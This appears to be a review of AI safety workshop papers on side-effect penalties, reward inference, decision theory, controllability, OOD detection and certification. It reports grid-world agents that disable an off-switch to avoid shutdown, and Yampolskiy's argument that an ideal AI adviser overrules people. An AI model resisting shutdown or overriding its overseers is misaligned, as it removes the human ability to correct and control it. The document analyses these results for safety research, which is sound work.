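For AUP, suppose the agent can attain totals of 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary rewards if it waits. These become 9, 8 and 7 after a push to the right, and 4, 8 and 2 after a push into the corner. The absolute changes add up to penalties of 2 and 10, and Scale is 24. With Turner and colleagues' default $\lambda$ of 0.67, the agent loses about 0.06 for pushing right and 0.28 for pushing into the corner. The goal is worth 1, and a two-step delay reduces that by less than 0.01 with their discount of 0.996 per step, so the agent takes the detour.

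The third total rose from 6 to 7 after the safe push. AUP penalises that rise, whereas relative reachability in its standard form counts only losses. Turner and colleagues penalised gains in ability for a reason connected with corrigibility. In another of their grids, the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch is a gain compared with doing nothing, because it preserves the agent's ability to pursue nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone is therefore zero, and the agent disables the switch.

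Even AUP must plan ahead to pass this test. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch is worth $1/(1-0.996)=250$ and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249, so a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1. The simpler, learned version of AUP failed for this reason. The version that planned nine steps ahead compared being on with being off, and did not disable the switch.

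This planning version passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests. Relative reachability failed two, the off-switch and a vase test like the one above, and an ordinary learner failed three. However, Turner and colleagues had tested relative reachability with the older baseline, in which the agent never acts. They expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues' own off-switch test supports the part about counting gains. Under the older baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the penalty counted both. They also pointed out that an agent penalised for gains may hold back from improving anything.

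The remaining difference is mostly practical. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside a small grid, while AUP worked with five random auxiliary rewards in the crate grid. Both methods also depend on inaction being safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. The agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because its effects are compared with those of a crash.

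These results from 2018 and 2019 come from agents that stored a separate value for each square or situation in a toy world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts Turner and colleagues' penalty to better suit larger systems. It replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs, whereas the original fixed it in advance. The method offers a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but the paper does not establish how often current models cause side effects. This adjustment presumably also requires someone to report which outcomes were undesirable, and the 2019 methods were intended to need less of that supervision.

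### Learning the wrong reward from a person's choices

A side-effect penalty limits the damage when the reward is wrong. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied one way the reward can become wrong. They presented the paper at the 2020 edition, in a session on value-aligned learning. The closest topic on the list is "Reward hacking and training corruption", since the robot in their paper misinterprets valid feedback and learns a corrupted reward from it.

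In one example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a larger, cheaper bag. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

The robot treats people as roughly rational. It assumes that someone with reward parameters $\theta$ picks option $c$ from the choice set $C$ with probability

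$$P(c\mid\theta,C)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c'))}$$

where $r_\theta(c)$ is the expected reward of the option and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the best one. The robot then updates its beliefs about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts out undecided between "prefers the flashy bag by one point" and "prefers the plain bag by one point", with $\beta=1$. If the shopper really had two options, the purchase has a probability of 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so the robot becomes 73% confident in the first. If the shopper saw only one bag, the purchase has a probability of 1 under both, and the robot should stay at 50%.

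Freedman and colleagues sorted such mistakes by how the robot's assumed set of options relates to the real one and by whether the person could choose the best option from the two sets combined. They simulated each kind 24 times in grids containing lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. Regret is the return the robot loses compared with a robot that knew the real options, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

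| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret | Typical effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 | Too high |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 | Too low |
| Yes | Partly overlaps the real set | −0.001 | Too high |
| No | Too large | 0.228 | Too low |
| No | Partly overlaps the real set | 2.059 | No clear tendency |

The last mistake did by far the most harm, with a worst case of 24.7. It is the only one where the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the robot assumes they had. Suppose a person has two real options that both cross a lot of lava, and takes the slightly better one. If every other route in the robot's assumed set is shorter and has less lava, the robot infers that the person prefers long routes through lava.

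The first two mistakes cancel out on average if they are equally likely. Suppose the person would make the same choice $c$ from either of two sets, $X$ and $Y$, and let $G(X,c)$ be the return the robot earns after reading $c$ as a choice from $X$. If the real set is $Y$ and the robot assumes $X$, its regret is $G(Y,c)-G(X,c)$. Swapping the sets reverses the sign, so the expected regret is zero. A particular mistake can still reduce the robot's return considerably.

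Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large assumed set, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. One of their own experiments shows the limits of this advice. They simulated a person who considered only routes ending at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean "end". The robot's assumed set was too large because it also included other routes, one of which avoided the lava altogether. The robot learned a badly wrong reward, and the regret was 0.666. A large set is a safer guess than an overlapping one, but the robot still needs some information about which options people overlook. The problem is smaller when the options are explicit, as when a person compares two trajectories the robot has shown them.

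### A bet against causal decision theory

The list has no topic for decision theory, but dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2020* includes one paper on it among the posters. The paper is about the principle an agent should use to choose in any situation, so the nearest topic is "Safety of AGI systems and the role of generality". In the journal version, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue that a popular principle leads agents to give money away.

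An agent following causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes, while one following evidential decision theory judges it by what to expect given that the agent takes it. The two theories lead to different choices when someone has predicted what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, there is a closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if they expected the agent to take that box alone. The causal theorist takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what is inside them, and usually ends up with $1,000. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the predictor offered causal theorists a worse deal. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore wanted a case in which the causal theorist could decline to pay without losing anything, but still chooses to pay.

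A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. A box the buyer takes therefore contains $3 with probability 0.25, so the seller expects to gain $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on each sale.

The causal theorist still buys a box. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box or the second box. The first box is full with probability $p_0+p_2$ and the second with probability $p_0+p_1$. These probabilities add up to $1+p_0$, so at least one of them is one half or more, and buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

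A second version makes the expected loss certain. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit to refusing the boxes on Tuesday, and on Monday sees Tuesday's purchase as an outside observer would, as a loss of $0.25, so paying $0.20 looks better. An agent who refused both offers would lose nothing.

The seller doesn't need to be very good at predicting. At 55% accuracy, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would still expect to gain at least $0.05, and she would make about $0.055 per sale. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and she has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

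The main reply is that causal decision theory, properly understood, does not recommend buying. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer use the buyer's beliefs from before deliberation. A buyer who leans towards the first box should realise that the seller probably foresaw this, which makes the second box look better, but leaning towards the second makes the first look better in turn. On Schwarz's version of the theory, the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, each box has an even chance of being full, and the buyer expects to gain $0.50, while the evidential theorist gains nothing.

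This is a good answer for an unpredictable buyer. But Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a random choice. No option then remains attractive once the buyer has settled on it. Schwarz accepts that there is no stable choice if the seller can foresee how the indecision ends. He thinks refusing the boxes is intuitively better than buying one, but could understand someone who said that rationality doesn't settle the choice. A program is in this position if the seller can read its code, so the answer is weakest for the agents most relevant to AI.

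Risk aversion is another possible response. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon, 2025) discusses a similar puzzle with a third option, an envelope containing a sure $40, and shows that a causal theorist who gives less weight to uncertain gains can take the envelope. In Solomon's example, the agent squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. Under this rule, one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes that is full with probability one half is worth −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25, so the buyer refuses it. But a buyer who expects the seller to have predicted the refusal will believe that both boxes are full, and will want one again. Risk aversion therefore makes the loss less likely, but the buyer's preference remains unstable.

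### Whether advanced AI can be controlled

Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wrote or co-wrote four of the 18 papers at the 2021 edition, according to dblp, including three of the seven posters. Much of that year's work on AGI thus depended on one person. The poster "Uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence" fits two topics, the one on AGI and the one on corrigibility and interruptibility. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a longer version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

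1. People will eventually have to control a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.
2. They will get only one chance.
3. When a mistake could end humanity, partial safety does not count as safety.
4. No method can make such a system completely safe.

Yampolskiy concludes that the control problem has no solution, and complains that researchers have assumed the opposite without proof.

The fourth step needs the most support, and one argument for it comes from computability theory. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that strict containment would require simulating a program that might include every program a computer can run, which is impossible in principle. Such results rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. They don't show that every individual program is uncheckable, and engineers can choose to build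 one they can check. Yampolskiy accepts this for simple cases, saying that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

Yampolskiy also quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argues that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone could ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. He was not optimistic, though, and thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but nobody would solve it in time. Yampolskiy responds by looking for actual proofs of impossibility. This is the right standard, but a proof that perfect safety is impossible would not settle what people should do.

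The third step is the reason. Yampolskiy says the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI". If so, a method that cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 1% would be extremely valuable, although under the third step it would have no value. Safety engineers also ask only for an acceptably low risk. The argument is stronger as a warning that an acceptable risk of extinction would have to be very small. The first step is also open to doubt, because it is a forecast, and governments or companies might decide not to build such a system.

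Yampolskiy also makes an argument that depends less on perfection. A car that obeys an order to stop at once, even in the middle of a motorway, is under human control but may kill its passengers. An AI that acts as an ideal adviser avoids such accidents by overruling people. In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "protected or respected, but not both". The conflict is real, though a car that pulls over at the next safe place partly respects the order and partly protects its passengers. The conflict becomes serious when the people giving the orders can no longer judge whether the machine is right to delay.

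### Law and accountability

The programme included few socio-technical papers, which deal with the institutions around a system as well as the system itself. "Socio-technical co-Design for Accountable Autonomous Software", by Ayan Banerjee and colleagues, was a poster in 2021 and fits the topic on accountability, responsibility and liability. The only paper in the 2023 session on governance and value alignment was by Diego Calanzone and four co-authors. dblp lists it as "An open source perspective on AI and alignment with the EU AI Act", and it fits the topic on regulation, standards and certification.

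The Act was still a draft when the workshop met that August. Such a law is hard to apply to open-source AI, because a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download has little control over who changes it or what they use it for. "Alignment" in the paper's title appears to mean complying with a law, so the only 2023 paper in a session named for value alignment was probably about legal compliance rather than how to give a machine the right goals.

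## Accepted work on robustness, uncertainty and certification

An image classifier can only choose among the classes in its training data. If a car's camera captures a type of road sign missing from that data, the classifier still labels it as one of the familiar signs, sometimes with high confidence. Detecting such inputs falls under the topic "Confidence, self-esteem and the distributional shift problem", and one paper at the 2020 edition examined whether existing detection methods were good enough.

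### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2020), Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tested whether a network's own uncertainty can be used to detect inputs unlike its training data. A white paper from the same institute, *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* by Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment.

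The baseline takes the classifier's highest class probability as its confidence. The team compared this baseline with four other methods. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. A deep ensemble averages several networks that start from different random values and are trained separately. The other two methods need only one run. In evidential deep learning, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and in learned confidence, it has an extra output that estimates how far to trust its answer.

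The team trained three network designs on each of three image collections, then tested them with unfamiliar images mixed in. For networks trained on German road signs, they added Belgian ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they added images from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They split the third collection, NWPU-RESISC45, into familiar and unfamiliar parts. They then discarded every answer below a confidence threshold and counted the correct and wrong answers that remained.

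Suppose, to illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, that a test has 800 familiar images, of which the classifier gets 760 right, and 200 unfamiliar ones, on which any answer is wrong. Without a threshold, the classifier makes 240 errors. A moderate threshold might remove 140 unfamiliar images and 25 of the familiar errors, but also 60 correct answers, leaving 700 correct answers and 75 errors. If the remaining 60 unfamiliar images have confidence scores as high as most familiar ones, a threshold that removes them will also remove most of the correct answers.

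Deep ensembles were best at detecting unfamiliar images, with evidential deep learning close behind, but every method missed a significant portion of them unless the threshold also seriously reduced performance on familiar images. Schwaiger and colleagues concluded that these methods alone are not sufficient for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

This matters for the kind of car that Henne and colleagues describe, in which a learned perception system runs beside a simpler one with no learned parts. A supervisor switches to the simpler system when the learned one seems unreliable, so that the car can stop on the hard shoulder. The car drives on past a hazard it has misread if the threshold is too low, and keeps stopping in ordinary traffic if it is too high.

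Better tuning would probably not have fixed the methods. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà later explained theoretically why a large family of uncertainty estimates fails at this task in classifiers built from ReLU units, a very common component of neural networks. Many newer detectors rely less on the classifier's confidence score and compare an input's internal features with those of the training data.

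Deep ensembles were still a standard point of comparison in 2026, but they still required a lot of computing resources because each member is a full network. BatchEnsemble requires fewer because its members share most of their weights. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found that it did worse than a deep ensemble and hardly differed from a single network in accuracy, calibration or out-of-distribution detection. On handwritten digits, its members were nearly identical. Such similarity limits an ensemble's usefulness, since disagreement between members is the sign that a prediction may be unreliable. The Fraunhofer group had already worked on this question, and dblp lists a 2021 paper by Heidemann, Schwaiger and Roscher on measuring the diversity of ensembles.

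By 2024 the workshop included work on the same problem in language models. Pedroza and colleagues list "Detecting Out-of-Distribution Text Using Topological Features of Transformer-Based Language Models", by Anj Simmons, Andres Pollano and Anupam Chaudhuri, in the session on generative AI. A transformer, the design behind most language models, computes how strongly each word in a text bears on every other. Treating the words as points and the strong links as lines gives a graph whose features, such as separate clusters and loops, can be counted. Text unlike the training data may produce an unusual graph. Such a detector could still miss a request for help with a dangerous task if the request is written in ordinary sentences.

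### How often a classifier will fail in use

A detector handles one input at a time, but a certifier also needs to know how often the system will fail overall. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to estimate this in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. The paper fits the workshop topic "Continuous V&V and predictability of AI safety properties". Xiaowei Huang was also an organiser of the workshop.

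Ordinary accuracy testing gives a failure rate for the test set, which may not resemble the inputs in actual use. Robustness testing checks whether small changes to an input alter the output, but ignores how often anyone will meet that input. Zhao and colleagues combined the two. They divided the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculated

$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

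$Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the error rate within that cell. Together, the $Op_i$ form the operational profile, a software engineering term for how people will use a program. $\lambda$ is then the probability that the classifier misclassifies the next input.

Take a road-sign classifier with four kinds of input. All the numbers are invented, and real cells are far smaller than these categories.

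| Conditions | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution to $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0020 |
| Low sun | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| Snow on the sign | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.0040 |

The total is 0.0112, or about one error in 89 signs. An unweighted average of the four error rates would be 0.115, about ten times as high. In a colder town, where snow covers 10% of signs and clear daylight accounts for 61%, the same classifier has a $\lambda$ of 0.047, so it fails about four times as often.

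Zhao and colleagues first measured the shortest distance between any two data points with different labels, then made the cells smaller than that so that each should have only one correct label. They estimated $Op_i$ by fitting a smooth density to the data, and $\lambda_i$ by drawing random points in the cell and counting the errors. They counted errors against the true label because a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable but mostly wrong. If a cell still contained points with different labels, they cautiously set its error rate to 1.

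| Data | Error on the test set | Average error rate across cells | Estimate of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the square, the errors lay mostly along the border between the two classes, which ran through the region where inputs were most frequent, so weighting by the operational profile raised the estimate above the unweighted average. On both image collections, the estimate was higher than the test error because small changes to the images often altered the output. For CIFAR-10, the estimate was about three times the test error.

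The method also gives an upper bound on $\lambda$ with 97.5% confidence, which a certifier would want. For the square, Zhao and colleagues report an estimate of 0.4891% and a bound of 0.4899%. This bound follows from their formula only if 0.000004, which they list as the variance, is actually the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound should be about 0.88%. They give no bound for the image collections.

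Scaling to images is a harder problem because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 250 divisions per side, a square has 62,500 cells and a cube has 15.6 million, and an image has thousands of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most frequent cells. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 would take about 43 hours if tested one after another.

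Cells with no data are also a problem because they have no labels. The method treats the classifier's majority answer there as the truth, so a region where the classifier is consistently wrong is counted as correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using human labelling to find such regions.

The operational profile can also guide testing. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue that testers waste effort on adversarial examples that will rarely occur in operation, and should look for likely ones instead. In the road-sign example, cutting the error rate in low sun from 0.05 to 0.02 lowers $\lambda$ more than halving the error rate in snow does. This advice is more useful for preventing accidents than attacks, because an attacker will pick the rare input that makes the system fail. Adversarial robustness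 remained unsolved in 2025 and 2026. Attackers can often still defeat a defence by adapting to it, and they can now also target language models, where a carefully worded prompt may override the developer's instructions.

### Building an assurance case

"Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases for Safety-Critical AI Components", by Michael Kläs and four colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, addresses how to decide whether a system is safe enough, which cannot be determined from its failure rate alone. dblp lists the paper in the 2021 session on certification, and it fits the workshop's topic on safety standards and certification.

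An assurance case is a tree with a main claim at the top, such as that a robot is safe to use in a given warehouse. The writers divide this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence such as a test result, and they state any assumptions they make. Kläs and colleagues saw two weaknesses in earlier cases for AI. The writers could seldom show that their smaller claims were complete, and they had trouble getting from a technical measurement to the conclusion that the system was safe enough. For example, a test may activate 90% of a network's neurons, but nobody knows whether 90% is enough.

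Their remedy is to divide the top claim at once into two, each with its own standard of acceptable risk:

- The risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Developers must keep adding safety measures as long as the benefit justifies the cost.
- The failure rate is below a fixed numerical limit, with a stated level of confidence.

Neither claim is enough on its own. Kläs and colleagues mention that a leading sign-recognition algorithm might misread one stop sign in 200. That may have been the best anyone could do at the time, but a car that ignored one stop sign in 200 would be dangerous. A fixed limit alone gives developers no reason to improve a system that already meets it, even when better technology becomes available.

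The limit can come from several principles. One is that a product must not noticeably raise people's overall risk of death, which requires very low failure rates. Another is that it must be at least as safe as comparable technology, but for many AI functions none exists. Kläs and colleagues use a third in their example, that the system should cause less harm than the people who now do the job.

The example is a mobile robot in a factory that has to recognise when a person is giving it the right of way. The dangerous error is to detect a signal that nobody gave. The numerical claim is that this happens in no more than one of $N$ cases, and Kläs and colleagues suggest that the chance of wrongly confirming it might have to be below 0.0001. They then assign each stage of development to the claim it can support:

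| Stage | Claim it supports | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Both | Developers define the task, the conditions of use and the limit |
| Construction | As low as practicable | They improve the model until further effort brings little gain |
| Analysis | As low as practicable | They look for weaknesses and return to construction |
| Testing | Numerical limit | Testers use fresh data that represent the conditions of use |
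| Operation | Both | Operators collect data for improvements and check that the conditions still match |

Testing can require many cases. Suppose $N$ is 10,000 (an invented figure) and the cases are independent. Testers then need enough cases $n$ that $(1-1/N)^n$, the probability of seeing no false detections if they occur at a rate of one in $N$, is at most 0.0001. This takes about 92,000 cases if there are no false detections, or about 118,000 if there is one.

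Kläs and colleagues do not derive $N$, because it depends on the product, so their structure organises the argument about how safe is safe enough but does not settle it. They also note that such a case could be attacked because too little is known about which safety measures work best for AI, and because there is little practical experience behind the numerical limits. They propose to address both problems by collecting data once the product is in use. To assess such a case, a certification body would need more expertise than for a checklist, and it could no longer say that it had only checked compliance with a standard.

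Assurance cases have since spread to general-purpose AI, where they are usually called safety cases. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) notes that this work has focused almost exclusively on large-scale risks from dangerous capabilities. It finds major gaps in the treatment of more immediate harm, which can arise when someone builds a general-purpose model into a safety-critical product. The factory robot is an example of such a product, so the older engineering work is still useful.

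### Using an explainable model to find hidden causes

An assurance case depends on a correct description of the conditions of use, and developers may overlook a condition that matters. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers such "unknown unknowns". Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß (2023), in *AI for Safety*, used explainable machine learning to search for them. The paper fits the topic "Explainable AI and interpretable AI".

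The analysts studied the system from outside with a second model that people can read, a random forest. This is a collection of decision trees that each sort cases by asking simple questions. Every branch ends in a cluster of similar cases, and the analysts examine the clusters one by one. Suppose one cluster holds all cases with heavy rain and a distance above 50 metres. If the system does badly in nearly all of them, the analysts have found a limitation and can state when it applies. If it does well in only half of them, something other than rain and distance must explain the difference. The cause could be a missing input feature, poor data or the model itself, and the analysts have to rule these out in turn.

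In their case study, Kurzidem and colleagues used this process to find that fog density was an unknown unknown: it affected the results, but the model had no input for it. The finding is useful because a developer can respond by measuring fog or restricting use in fog. However, this is only one case, and the method leaves a good deal to human judgement. A cluster with mixed results shows that something is missing, but somebody still has to think of fog and have data on it.

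### Certifying learned components in aircraft

Aviation is a hard test for all these methods because its authorities expect detailed evidence before an aircraft flies. Christophe Gabreau of Airbus and three co-authors from Thales described the obstacles in "Artificial Intelligence for Future Skies", a position paper from the same 2021 session on certification. They belonged to a working group of more than 500 engineers run jointly by two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States.

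The main obstacle is specification. A neural network's behaviour depends on learned numbers that correspond to no particular requirement, so the training data serve as part of the specification. Gabreau and colleagues point out that if a set of runway images defines what a runway is, there is nothing to check the set against. They conclude that engineers also need requirements that are independent of the data.

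Other obstacles follow from this one. Engineers have to show that the data cover every situation the aircraft may meet, and that small changes in the input or in the training process do not cause unexpected behaviour. Two of the Thales co-authors, Béatrice Pesquet-Popescu and Fateh Kaakai, had a paper at the same workshop, on attacking networks that predict numerical values. Explanations are also difficult because people need different kinds. A pilot needs a short one almost at once, while an accident investigator needs a complete file and can wait. Some of the best explanation tools are also learned models, which raises the question of who checks them. Kurzidem and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing a second model that people can inspect.

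The working group proposed a development process with written requirements for the data and the model, and a test set that developers do not use for training or tuning. The group limited its first standard to models that stop learning before they enter service. This made the task more manageable but excluded systems that keep changing after approval, which are the hardest case for continuous verification and validation.

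Gabreau and colleagues expected the first issue by mid-2023 and called that schedule very ambitious. Aerospace Innovations reports that EUROCAE published a taxonomy of AI in aviation in December 2024, while the main standard, ED-324, was still under development. Its expected publication date later moved to 2026. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *AI/ML and Autonomy in Avionics* lists a talk on the initiative for 3 June 2026 by Kaakai, who had become co-chair of the group. After publication, aviation authorities would still have to accept the standard as a way of meeting their rules.

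Aviation regulators have also been preparing guidance on AI. According to ICAO's *Session 8 Artificial Intelligence is driving the future*, Europe's EASA received 900 comments from 34 organisations when it consulted on AI in 2023, and it has published a second issue of its concept paper. The FAA in the United States began a roadmap in 2024.

Manufacturers have practical reasons to want agreement on certification. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer say in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that machine learning could help crews in poor visibility and predict the best flight path, tasks that are difficult for conventional engineering. But progress from research to passenger aircraft has been slow. In 2024, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw reported in *ML meets aerospace* that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.
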